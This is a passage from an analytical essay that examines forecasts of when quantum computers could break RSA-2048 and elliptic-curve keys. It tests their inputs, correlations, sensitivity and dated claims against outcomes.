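| 0.1% to 0.05% | 3,970 | 2,280 | 1.7 times |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 900 | 660 | 1.4 times |

A machine that has just passed the error-correction threshold will show very fast growth in generalized logical qubits, and that growth can't last. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat them as an ordinary channel and divide ln(F) by the latest growth rate. Sevilla and Riedel instead extrapolate the record qubit count and the record error rate separately, then combine them for each future date. For superconducting machines, their median date for reaching 4,100 generalized logical qubits, which they take as the threshold for breaking RSA-2048, was early 2050, with a 90% range from mid-2039 to mid-2058.

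The diminishing returns also affect what engineers are likely to work on. Sevilla and Riedel suggest that once gate error rates are below the threshold, adding physical qubits may produce more logical qubits than putting the same effort into better gates. The error trend could then flatten because engineers had switched to adding qubits, and that wouldn't necessarily delay the machine.

Combining two separate records has a drawback, because they may come from different machines. Sevilla and Riedel looked for a trade-off among 40 machines of all types and found that, for a given year, those with more qubits tended to have higher error rates. They were 98.8% confident in the direction of this relationship. Their estimates imply that a machine with twice the typical number of qubits for its year has an error rate about 50% higher than typical.

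Whether the larger machine is better depends on the starting error rate. At 0.1%, doubling the qubits and accepting 50% more errors would still increase the number of logical qubits by a third, but at 0.5% it would cut the number by about two thirds. The evidence was weaker for superconducting machines alone, with confidence falling to 84.5%. The forecast ignores the trade-off and lists this among the assumptions that make its dates optimistic.

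This relationship compares machines built at about the same time, some designed to be large and others to be accurate, so it doesn't estimate ρ. In the shared-factor simulation, ρ describes whether unusually fast progress in qubit numbers over several years tends to accompany unusually fast progress in gates. It could do so even with a trade-off between individual machines, if more money improved the whole field while each laboratory still had to choose what to prioritise.

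The measure also leaves out connections between qubits. Sevilla and Riedel point out that many separate two-qubit devices could count as one very large computer with a low error rate, although together they couldn't run anything useful. They assume that connectivity will roughly keep pace with the other improvements.

A larger problem is that the formula fixes how efficiently a machine uses its qubits. A machine built to Gidney's 2025 design, with 897,864 qubits and 0.1% errors, could break RSA-2048 but would score only 226, about an eighteenth of what the forecast requires. Some of the difference comes from needing fewer logical qubits, but most comes from needing fewer physical qubits for each one. Anyone updating the forecast would have to change the overhead formula as well as the 4,100 threshold.

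### Whether independence is conservative

Grover and colleagues acknowledge that two of their channels are physically linked, because better codes reduce the number of qubits needed. They argue that treating the channels as independent therefore makes the forecast too late, if anything.

The link they cite doesn't give the forecast a margin of safety, because their model counts logical qubits. Better codes don't reduce the number of logical qubits required, and the growth rate taken from IBM's roadmap already includes the effect of better codes. They would be right if the model counted physical qubits, since a fixed requirement would then leave out the savings from better codes, much as separate thresholds left out the savings from better gates.

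Other physical links could make the forecast too early. For example, denser codes can be harder to decode. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues compare two ways of breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with cat qubits. A simple repetition code needs 126,133 qubits, while a denser code needs 38,581 but places tighter demands on scheduling and the decoder. In the four-channel model, progress in codes never makes decoding harder. If it did, the decoder would become the slowest channel once its required factor had grown roughly ninefold, from 60 to about 530.

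Sevilla and Riedel found a trade-off that suggests larger machines may also have worse gates. The gate-error channel needs a threefold improvement. If building a much larger chip made typical gates about four times worse, this channel would need a twelvefold improvement and would take as long as the logical qubits. Both links would have to be fairly strong to change the date, but physical links could delay it as well as bring it forward.

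Statistical independence is a separate assumption, and the claim holds up better for it. If shared causes make the four rates rise and fall together, all four channels are at least as likely to be ready by a given date as the independent calculation implies. Assuming independence therefore makes the forecast later when there is only one route. With two routes, full dependence lowered the chance of a machine by 2035 from 96% to 82%, so assuming independence would make the forecast too early.

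A late forecast is also less cautious for someone who has to protect data. Suppose an organisation will migrate now if the chance of a machine by the end of 2030 is above 20%. In the single-route example, assuming independence gives a 17% chance, so it would wait. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 25%, so it would migrate. An organisation that wanted to be cautious without estimating the correlation could use the upper bound, 28%.

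## Checking the forecast for errors and against outcomes

A forecaster can check a model of this kind by changing its inputs to see how far the date moves, and by comparing its dated claims with what has since happened. Changing the inputs doesn't require waiting for events:

1. Recalculate the published date from the published inputs.
2. Change one input at a time, within the range that its evidence allows.
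3. Change several inputs together.
4. Remove each channel in turn, and add any that may be missing.
5. Replace rates taken from company plans with rates measured in the past.
6. Write down each new date, and rank the changes by how far they move it.

Recalculating a forecast catches mistakes in the arithmetic but not in the inputs. Grover and colleagues released the code for their other model, which has a hardware trend and a software trend. They report that an independent reproduction in August 2026 came within 0.3 years of all 18 published percentiles.

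### Changing one input at a time

The four-channel model gives 2032.3 for RSA-2048 without acceleration. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | New date | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|
| Logical-qubit rate of 0.536 (past trends) | 2038.9 | +6.6 |
| Decoder rate of 0.4 | 2036.2 | +4.0 |
| Logical-qubit rate of 0.7 | 2035.9 | +3.6 |
| Start from 100 logical qubits, same rate | 2030.1 | −2.2 |
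| IonQ's logical-qubit target instead of IBM's | 2030.1 | −2.2 |
| Logical-qubit factor of 1,400 instead of 1,000 | 2032.6 | +0.3 |
| Gate-error rate of 0.27 (past trend) | 2032.3 | 0 |
| Code-efficiency factor of 10 instead of 3 | 2032.3 | 0 |

Replacing IBM's plan with past trends changes the forecast most. In Le Régent's data, the number of physical qubits in superconducting machines doubles every 2.6 years, which is 0.267 e-folds a year. The estimated number of physical qubits per logical qubit fell by about 0.269 e-folds a year between the 2019 and 2025 designs. If both trends continue, logical qubits grow at 0.536 e-folds a year, about half the rate in IBM's plan. The second trend comes from designs on paper, so the combined rate isn't truly historical, but it is close to the rate of the fastest-improving technologies in Benson and Magee's data, about 0.5.

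IonQ's plan moves the date the other way. PostQuantum, a commentary site, lists the company's target as 40,000 to 80,000 logical qubits by 2030. Even the lower figure implies 2.65 e-folds a year, so the logical qubits would be ready in 2028 and the arrival date would depend on when the decoder is ready. IonQ builds trapped-ion machines, though, so the decoder figures may not apply to it. The choice of company therefore affects the date far more than whether the required factor is 1,000 or 1,400.

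A forecaster should base each input's range on the evidence for that input. Varying every input by the same percentage is simpler, but it treats a rate measured over six years as no more reliable than one based on a single demonstration.

*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* reports a similar pattern. The date at which quantum computers overtake ordinary ones is quite robust for Shor's algorithm, but many technical inputs change it substantially for Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method. Shor's algorithm has such a large advantage over classical factoring that hardware speed hardly matters once the machine is big enough. The date for Shor's algorithm is still uncertain because it depends on how quickly the number of qubits grows.

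Grover and colleagues tested their other model in a similar way and concluded that no single change moves either of two representative dates by more than about 3.6 years. That result depends on how far they varied the inputs. In their stalled-hardware case, RSA-2048 becomes breakable in 2035.3 instead of 2032.5, a surprisingly small delay for a stall.

In this model, hardware reduces the attack's running time by a growing number of powers of ten each year. Lowering the rate from 1.20 to 1.05 only slows the growth of those yearly gains. At a rate of exactly 1, the gains would stay at about 0.31 powers of ten a year, and the model would still predict that RSA-2048 would be broken around mid-2037. To represent a real stall, a forecaster would have to reduce the yearly gain itself.

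### Changing several inputs together

Changing one input at a time can't show how inputs interact. This table varies the two rates that matter most:

| Decoder rate | Logical-qubit rate 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2039.8 | 2035.9 | 2032.3 | 2030.6 |
| 0.7 | 2039.8 | 2035.9 | 2032.3 | 2031.8 |
| 0.4 | 2039.8 | 2036.2 | 2036.2 | 2036.2 |

If decoders improve at only 0.4 e-folds a year, the forecast arrival date is the same whether logical qubits grow at 0.7 or 1.5 e-folds a year. A test that kept the decoder at its published rate would not have shown this.

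Slowing two improvements together causes a delay shorter than the sum of their separate delays. Halving the logical-qubit rate delays the machine by 6.3 years and halving the decoder rate delays it by 1.9, but halving both still delays it by 6.3, because the decoder reaches its threshold by the time the qubits reach theirs. Speeding up two improvements together can save more time than the sum of their separate savings. Doubling the logical-qubit rate saves 2.2 years and doubling the decoder rate saves nothing, but doubling both saves 3.1.

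### Removing and adding channels

Removing the decoder, gate-error or code-efficiency channel leaves the date at 2032.3, while removing the logical qubits brings it forward to 2030.1. The probability of arrival by a given date is more sensitive to which channels are included. In the invented example with independent channels, removing the decoder raises the chance of a machine by 2032.3 from 41% to 48%. Adding a fifth channel identical to the decoder instead lowers the chance to 35%, and adding one as slow as the logical qubits lowers it to 21%.

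The list of bottlenecks may well be too short. PostQuantum discusses a paper by Jurczak on why useful quantum computers always seem to be about five years away. The explanation is that solving one problem exposes another. For example, lowering logical error rates makes the decoder the bottleneck, and reducing other resource needs leaves magic-state factories or cooling as the largest requirement. If this is right, a forecast based only on today's bottlenecks will usually be too early.

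IBM's roadmap includes a requirement that the four channels leave out, the number of gates a machine can run before an error spoils the result. IBM's *The future of computing is quantum-centric* (2026) promises that a machine called Starling will run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits in 2029. Its successor, Blue Jay, is supposed to run a billion gates by "2033+".

The number of gates would therefore grow tenfold in four years, or 0.58 e-folds a year. At that rate, IBM would reach the 2.7 billion Toffoli gates usually used as the baseline for breaking RSA-2048 1.7 years after Blue Jay, in about 2034.7. IBM's machines would have enough logical qubits two years before they could run the whole attack.

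This estimate could be wrong in either direction. IBM may be counting simpler gates, several of which make up one Toffoli, which would make the date later. A design that needs fewer than a billion Toffolis would return the date to about 2033. The plus sign also means that IBM has set no deadline. If 2,000 logical qubits arrived in 2035 instead of 2033, the growth rate would be 0.84 and the machine would reach 1,400 logical qubits in about 2034.6.

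### Work left after the last threshold

A machine could meet every threshold in separate tests and still be unable to run continuously for five days. *Quantum Horizon* allows for this with a readiness lag of 2 to 12 years between having enough physical qubits and operating a machine large enough for the attack.

A lag comes after all the channels, so, unlike a delay in one channel, it always pushes back the arrival date by its full length. In the invented four-channel example, a lag of 2 to 12 years moves the date to between 2034.3 and 2044.3. If all lags from 2 to 12 years are equally likely, the chance of a machine by the start of 2035 falls from 79% to 8%, and the chance by the start of 2040 is 48%. This is the largest effect of any change in this section.

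Adding the full lag would probably be a mistake, though. The four-channel model counts logical qubits, and IBM's plan refers to logical qubits in machines that customers can use, so the growth rate already accounts for much of the work of turning hardware into a working computer. The full lag belongs in a forecast based on physical qubits, which is how *Quantum Horizon* uses it. A forecast based on logical qubits should add only the time for work that the roadmap leaves out. Nobody has built a machine of this size, so neither forecast can use a lag measured from past cases.

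The forecast in *Quantum Horizon* for Bitcoin's elliptic-curve keys, which take somewhat fewer resources to break than RSA-2048, combines two sources:

- The hardware simulation, which includes the falling qubit requirement and the readiness lag, centres on about 2052.
- Surveys of experts by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, centre on 2038 to 2040 in this study's reading.

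Each source gets half the weight. The combined distribution has two peaks and gives about a one-in-six chance by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The median is near 2046, in the trough between the peaks.

With equal weights, the median is the year by which the probabilities from the two sources add up to 100%, and it isn't the central estimate of either source. Someone who planned for 2046 would be about seven years late if the experts were right and six years early if the simulation was. New evidence that favoured one source would move the forecast away from 2046, towards that source's peak.

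The median also depends heavily on the weights. It is about 2050 if the surveys get a quarter of the weight and about 2041 if they get three quarters. The trough may be shallow, because the rounded probabilities imply an average of 3 percentage points a year between 2040 and 2050, slightly more than between 2035 and 2040. The disagreement between the sources is therefore a better reason to distrust the median than the lack of outcomes near it.

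The early probability comes almost entirely from the surveys. The chance by 2035 is 8% when the surveys have a quarter of the weight and 24% when they have three quarters, which implies about 32% from the surveys alone and about zero from the simulation. The one-in-six chance is therefore roughly half the survey figure, and removing the readiness lag hardly changes it, as *Quantum Horizon* reports.

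### Dated forecasts that have come due

Few forecasts in this field are precise enough to check. The US National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) concluded that a scalable, fully error-corrected machine "appears to be far off", which is too vague for any arrival date to prove wrong. Sevilla and Riedel were more precise in 2020, giving less than a 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation with superconducting hardware before 2026.

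That deadline has passed, and the forecast seems to have been correct. On the forecast's measure, a machine needs a score of 1 to support one logical qubit. IBM's Condor chip has 1,121 physical qubits, so it would score only 0.28 even if its gate error rate were 0.1%. Google's Willow has 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.3%, which gives it a score of 0.007, hardly higher than that of the best machine in 2019.

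The verdict would be different under a looser definition. More than a year before the deadline, Willow stored one logical qubit with an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle, and its errors fell as the code grew. Someone could call that a proof of concept, although storing a qubit isn't the same as computing with it. At that error rate, an error occurs about once every 700 cycles, which take less than a thousandth of a second.

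The forecast also covered only superconducting hardware. By June 2026, according to *Quantum Horizon*, Quantinuum had demonstrated 48 logical qubits on its Helios machine, and a team from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra had demonstrated up to 96. Helios uses trapped ions, and the other system uses neutral atoms. A reader who applied the 2020 forecast to quantum computing in general would have been misled.

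A forecast deserves only a little credit for giving a low probability to one event that then didn't happen. Sevilla and Riedel gave a 95% chance that it wouldn't happen, while a rival who gave the event a 30% chance would have put that figure at 70%. The outcome therefore favours Sevilla and Riedel over that rival by a factor of about 1.4.

Their other forecast, of less than a 5% chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039, has not been proved wrong, but it is out of date because the required score has fallen. The forecast assumed a score of 4,100, which today's machines are nowhere near. A machine built to Gidney's 2025 design could break the key with a score of 226, which is 2.9 e-folds lower. Their median path covers 13.4 e-folds in about 30 years, so at that average pace the lower target would move the median from 2050 to about 2043. The same calculation moves the 5% date from 2039 to about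 2035. These shifts are probably too small, because growth in their measure slows over time.

An older forecast by Michele Mosca is also coming due. According to Grover and colleagues, he gave a one-in-seven chance of a quantum computer that threatens encryption by 2026 and about one in two by 2031. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine. If none exists by the end of 2026, the chance by 2031 should fall even if nothing else changes:

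**(0.50 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.42**

The formula removes the outcomes that didn't happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It applies to any curve of P(T ≤ year), but if a machine had already been built in secret, the apparent lack of an arrival would be misleading.

### How current forecasts compare

Recent forecasts disagree by decades, partly because they date different achievements:

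| Source | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grover and colleagues, four channels | Breaking RSA-2048 | 2032 |
| Global Risk Institute survey of 2025, as Grover and colleagues report it | A CRQC | Median of 2029 to 2032 |
| Dallaire-Demers and colleagues | Breaking Bitcoin's 256-bit curve | 2027 to 2033 |
| *Quantum Horizon* | Breaking elliptic-curve keys | 30% by 2040, 60% by 2050 |
| Forecasts cited in the quantum advantage calculator paper | Breaking RSA-2048 | Late 2030s to mid-2040s |

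Intro to Quantum's *Timelines* predicts the first commercially useful applications for about 2035 to 2040, assuming exponential growth to several million qubits. That is later than the 2032 date for breaking RSA-2048, so the two forecasts are compatible only if codebreaking comes first. It could, because breaking a key may now take fewer qubits than those applications.

The window forecast by Dallaire-Demers and colleagues depends on assumptions about error rates, code distances and the supply of magic states. Its early end looks very unlikely. They note that nobody has run the full algorithm even on a small curve of the relevant kind, so building the machine by 2027 would mean going from the 6-bit test problem to the 256-bit one in little more than a year.

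The expert survey should be the most useful comparison, but the published accounts of it conflict. Grover and colleagues report a median of 2029 to 2032 and a 34% chance by 2030. A median of 2029 would require at least a 50% chance by 2030, so the early end of that range can't come from the same distribution as the 34%. *Quantum Horizon* puts the centre of the institute's surveys eight or nine years later and implies a chance of about 32% by 2035.

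The two accounts give similar probabilities for years that are far apart, so one of them may have the wrong year. The later year fits better with the 2022 survey, which gave a 50% probability by 2037, although experts could have changed their minds after the resource estimates fell. A forecaster should get the probabilities and the exact question from the survey itself before using either account of it.

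### When agreement counts as evidence

Grover and colleagues say that the agreement of five independent outside timelines with their dates is "convergent support rather than proof". They distinguish this agreement from a check against outcomes, and acknowledge that the earliest event that could test their forecast is around 2030. But the agreement provides much less support than a reader might expect from five timelines.

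A model's agreement with a source supports the model only if that agreement would have been less likely had the model been wrong. Agreement with IBM's roadmap or Gidney's estimate can't support this model, because the model takes its growth rate from the roadmap and its target from the estimate.

Two others are deadlines for changing encryption. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to deprecate RSA-2048 by 2030 and disallow it by 2035. The National Security Agency wants national-security systems to finish migrating by 2035. Officials base such dates on how long migration takes and how much risk they will accept, so a 2035 deadline doesn't mean they expect a machine that year. A cautious agency could set the same deadline even if it thought the chance of one by then was only 5%.

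That leaves the expert survey, which does estimate an arrival date. Accounts of the survey disagree, which makes it weaker evidence. Even if they agreed, it wouldn't be fully independent, because the experts have presumably read IBM's roadmap and Gidney's paper too.

The choice of comparisons also matters, because the five omit Sevilla and Riedel's forecast and the forecasts of the late 2030s to mid-2040s. Some forecasts that overlap share a source. *Quantum Cyber-Attack on Blockchain-based VANET* (2023), a study of attacks on networks of vehicles, extrapolates IBM's roadmap to 4,099 qubits and gets 2032 to 2044. The early end of that range matches the four-channel date, but the forecast again relies on IBM's plan. The twelve-year range also shows how much the result depends on how a forecaster extends the roadmap.

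Agreement between the two models by Grover and colleagues adds no evidence either, because they calibrated the models to agree. They also say their model matches the past fall in the number of physical qubits required, but the four-channel formula has no term for it.

A real test would be to forecast a milestone whose date is already known, using only information from before that date, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs. The first useful test of the four-channel model will probably be the number of logical qubits in 2029.

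### Which observation should change which input

Grover and colleagues propose publishing each yearly revision of the model beside the old ones. Keeping the old versions stops forecasters from quietly forgetting their misses. They list five things to watch: qubit numbers, logical error rates, decoder delay, magic-state factories and published resource estimates. They say each belongs to one channel and should update that channel's acceleration factor.

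Hardware results should change the baseline rate or the required factor. The acceleration factor, A, is usually the wrong input to change, because only a measured effect of AI should change it. A company's missed milestone is not evidence about AI, and A can't represent a delay because it can't go below 1.

**Logical qubits.** IBM plans 200 in 2029 and growth of 0.58 e-folds a year after that. A forecaster can replace the starting count with the observed one and keep the later growth rate:

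| Observation | Date for 1,400 logical qubits |
|---|---|
| 200 in 2029 | 2032.4 |
| 100 in 2029 | 2033.6 |
| 50 in 2029 | 2034.8 |
| 200 in 2031 | 2034.4 |

Each halving of the 2029 count delays the forecast arrival by 1.2 years. These dates still assume IBM's later growth rate, and missing the 2029 count would be a reason to lower that rate too.

How far to lower a rate depends on how noisy the record is. Suppose the forecaster starts with a rate of 1.1 and an uncertainty of 0.44, which roughly matches the spread in the invented example. Farmer and Lafond's relationship suggests yearly shocks of about 0.86, so a rate measured over n years has an error of about 0.86 / √n. Weighting the old rate and the measured one by their precision gives

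**weight on the measured rate = 0.44² / (0.44² + 0.86² / n)**

The observed growth rate gets 21% of the weight after one year and 44% after three, so a single good or bad year should change the forecast only a little. If logical qubits grew at only 0.7 for three years, the new rate would be 0.92 and the forecast date would be 2034.2. Keeping the old rate of 1.1 for future growth would give 2033.4, and switching entirely to 0.7 would give 2035.9.

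**Logical error rates.** On Willow, each increase of two in the code distance cuts logical errors by a factor of 2.14. Grover and colleagues would treat it as good news if this factor stayed at two or more, but that isn't enough for an affordable machine. Extending Willow's results to a logical error rate of 10<sup>−12</sup>, with 2d² physical qubits per logical qubit, gives:

| Reduction in errors per step | Code distance | Physical qubits for 1,400 logical ones |
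|---|---|---|
| 2.14 | 63 | 11.1 million |
| 4 | 35 | 3.4 million |
| 10 | 21 | 1.2 million |

This indicator depends on gate quality, so it should change the forecast for the gate-error channel as well as the code-efficiency one. Raising it from 2.14 to 10 requires gates about 4.7 times better. Using 4.7 instead of 3 as the required factor lengthens the gate-error channel from 2.7 to 3.9 years, which is still shorter than the time for the logical qubits.

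**Decoder delay.** The decoder's delay has to fall by at least 0.65 e-folds a year, or it will push the machine's arrival past 2032.3. At that rate, the delay would drop from 60 microseconds to about 16 by early 2028 and 8.5 by early 2029. If it is above those values and the pace doesn't change, the decoder becomes the binding channel. The measurements should come from codes of increasing size, since a decoder that is fast enough for a small code may not keep up with a larger code.

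**Magic states.** Once a first factory works, the forecaster can measure this channel's starting level and calculate the factor by which it must grow. A five-day run with 2.7 billion Toffoli gates needs enough magic states for about 6,250 Toffolis a second. Suppose a factory in 2028 could supply 100 a second and output grew at 1.0 e-folds a year. Output would reach the target in 2032.1, just before the logical qubits reach theirs. If the factory supplied only one a second, output would not reach the target until 2036.7, and this channel would determine the arrival date. If nobody has built a factory by 2029, the forecaster should move the start of this channel back a year for each further year without one.

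**Resource estimates.** Only a fall in the number of logical qubits needed should change the required factor in this model. Each halving brings the date forward by 0.63 years until the decoder becomes the slowest channel. A new design that needs fewer physical qubits but the same number of logical ones should not change the factor. It might justify a higher growth rate for logical qubits, but only if the hardware can use the design and the company's roadmap doesn't already assume it.
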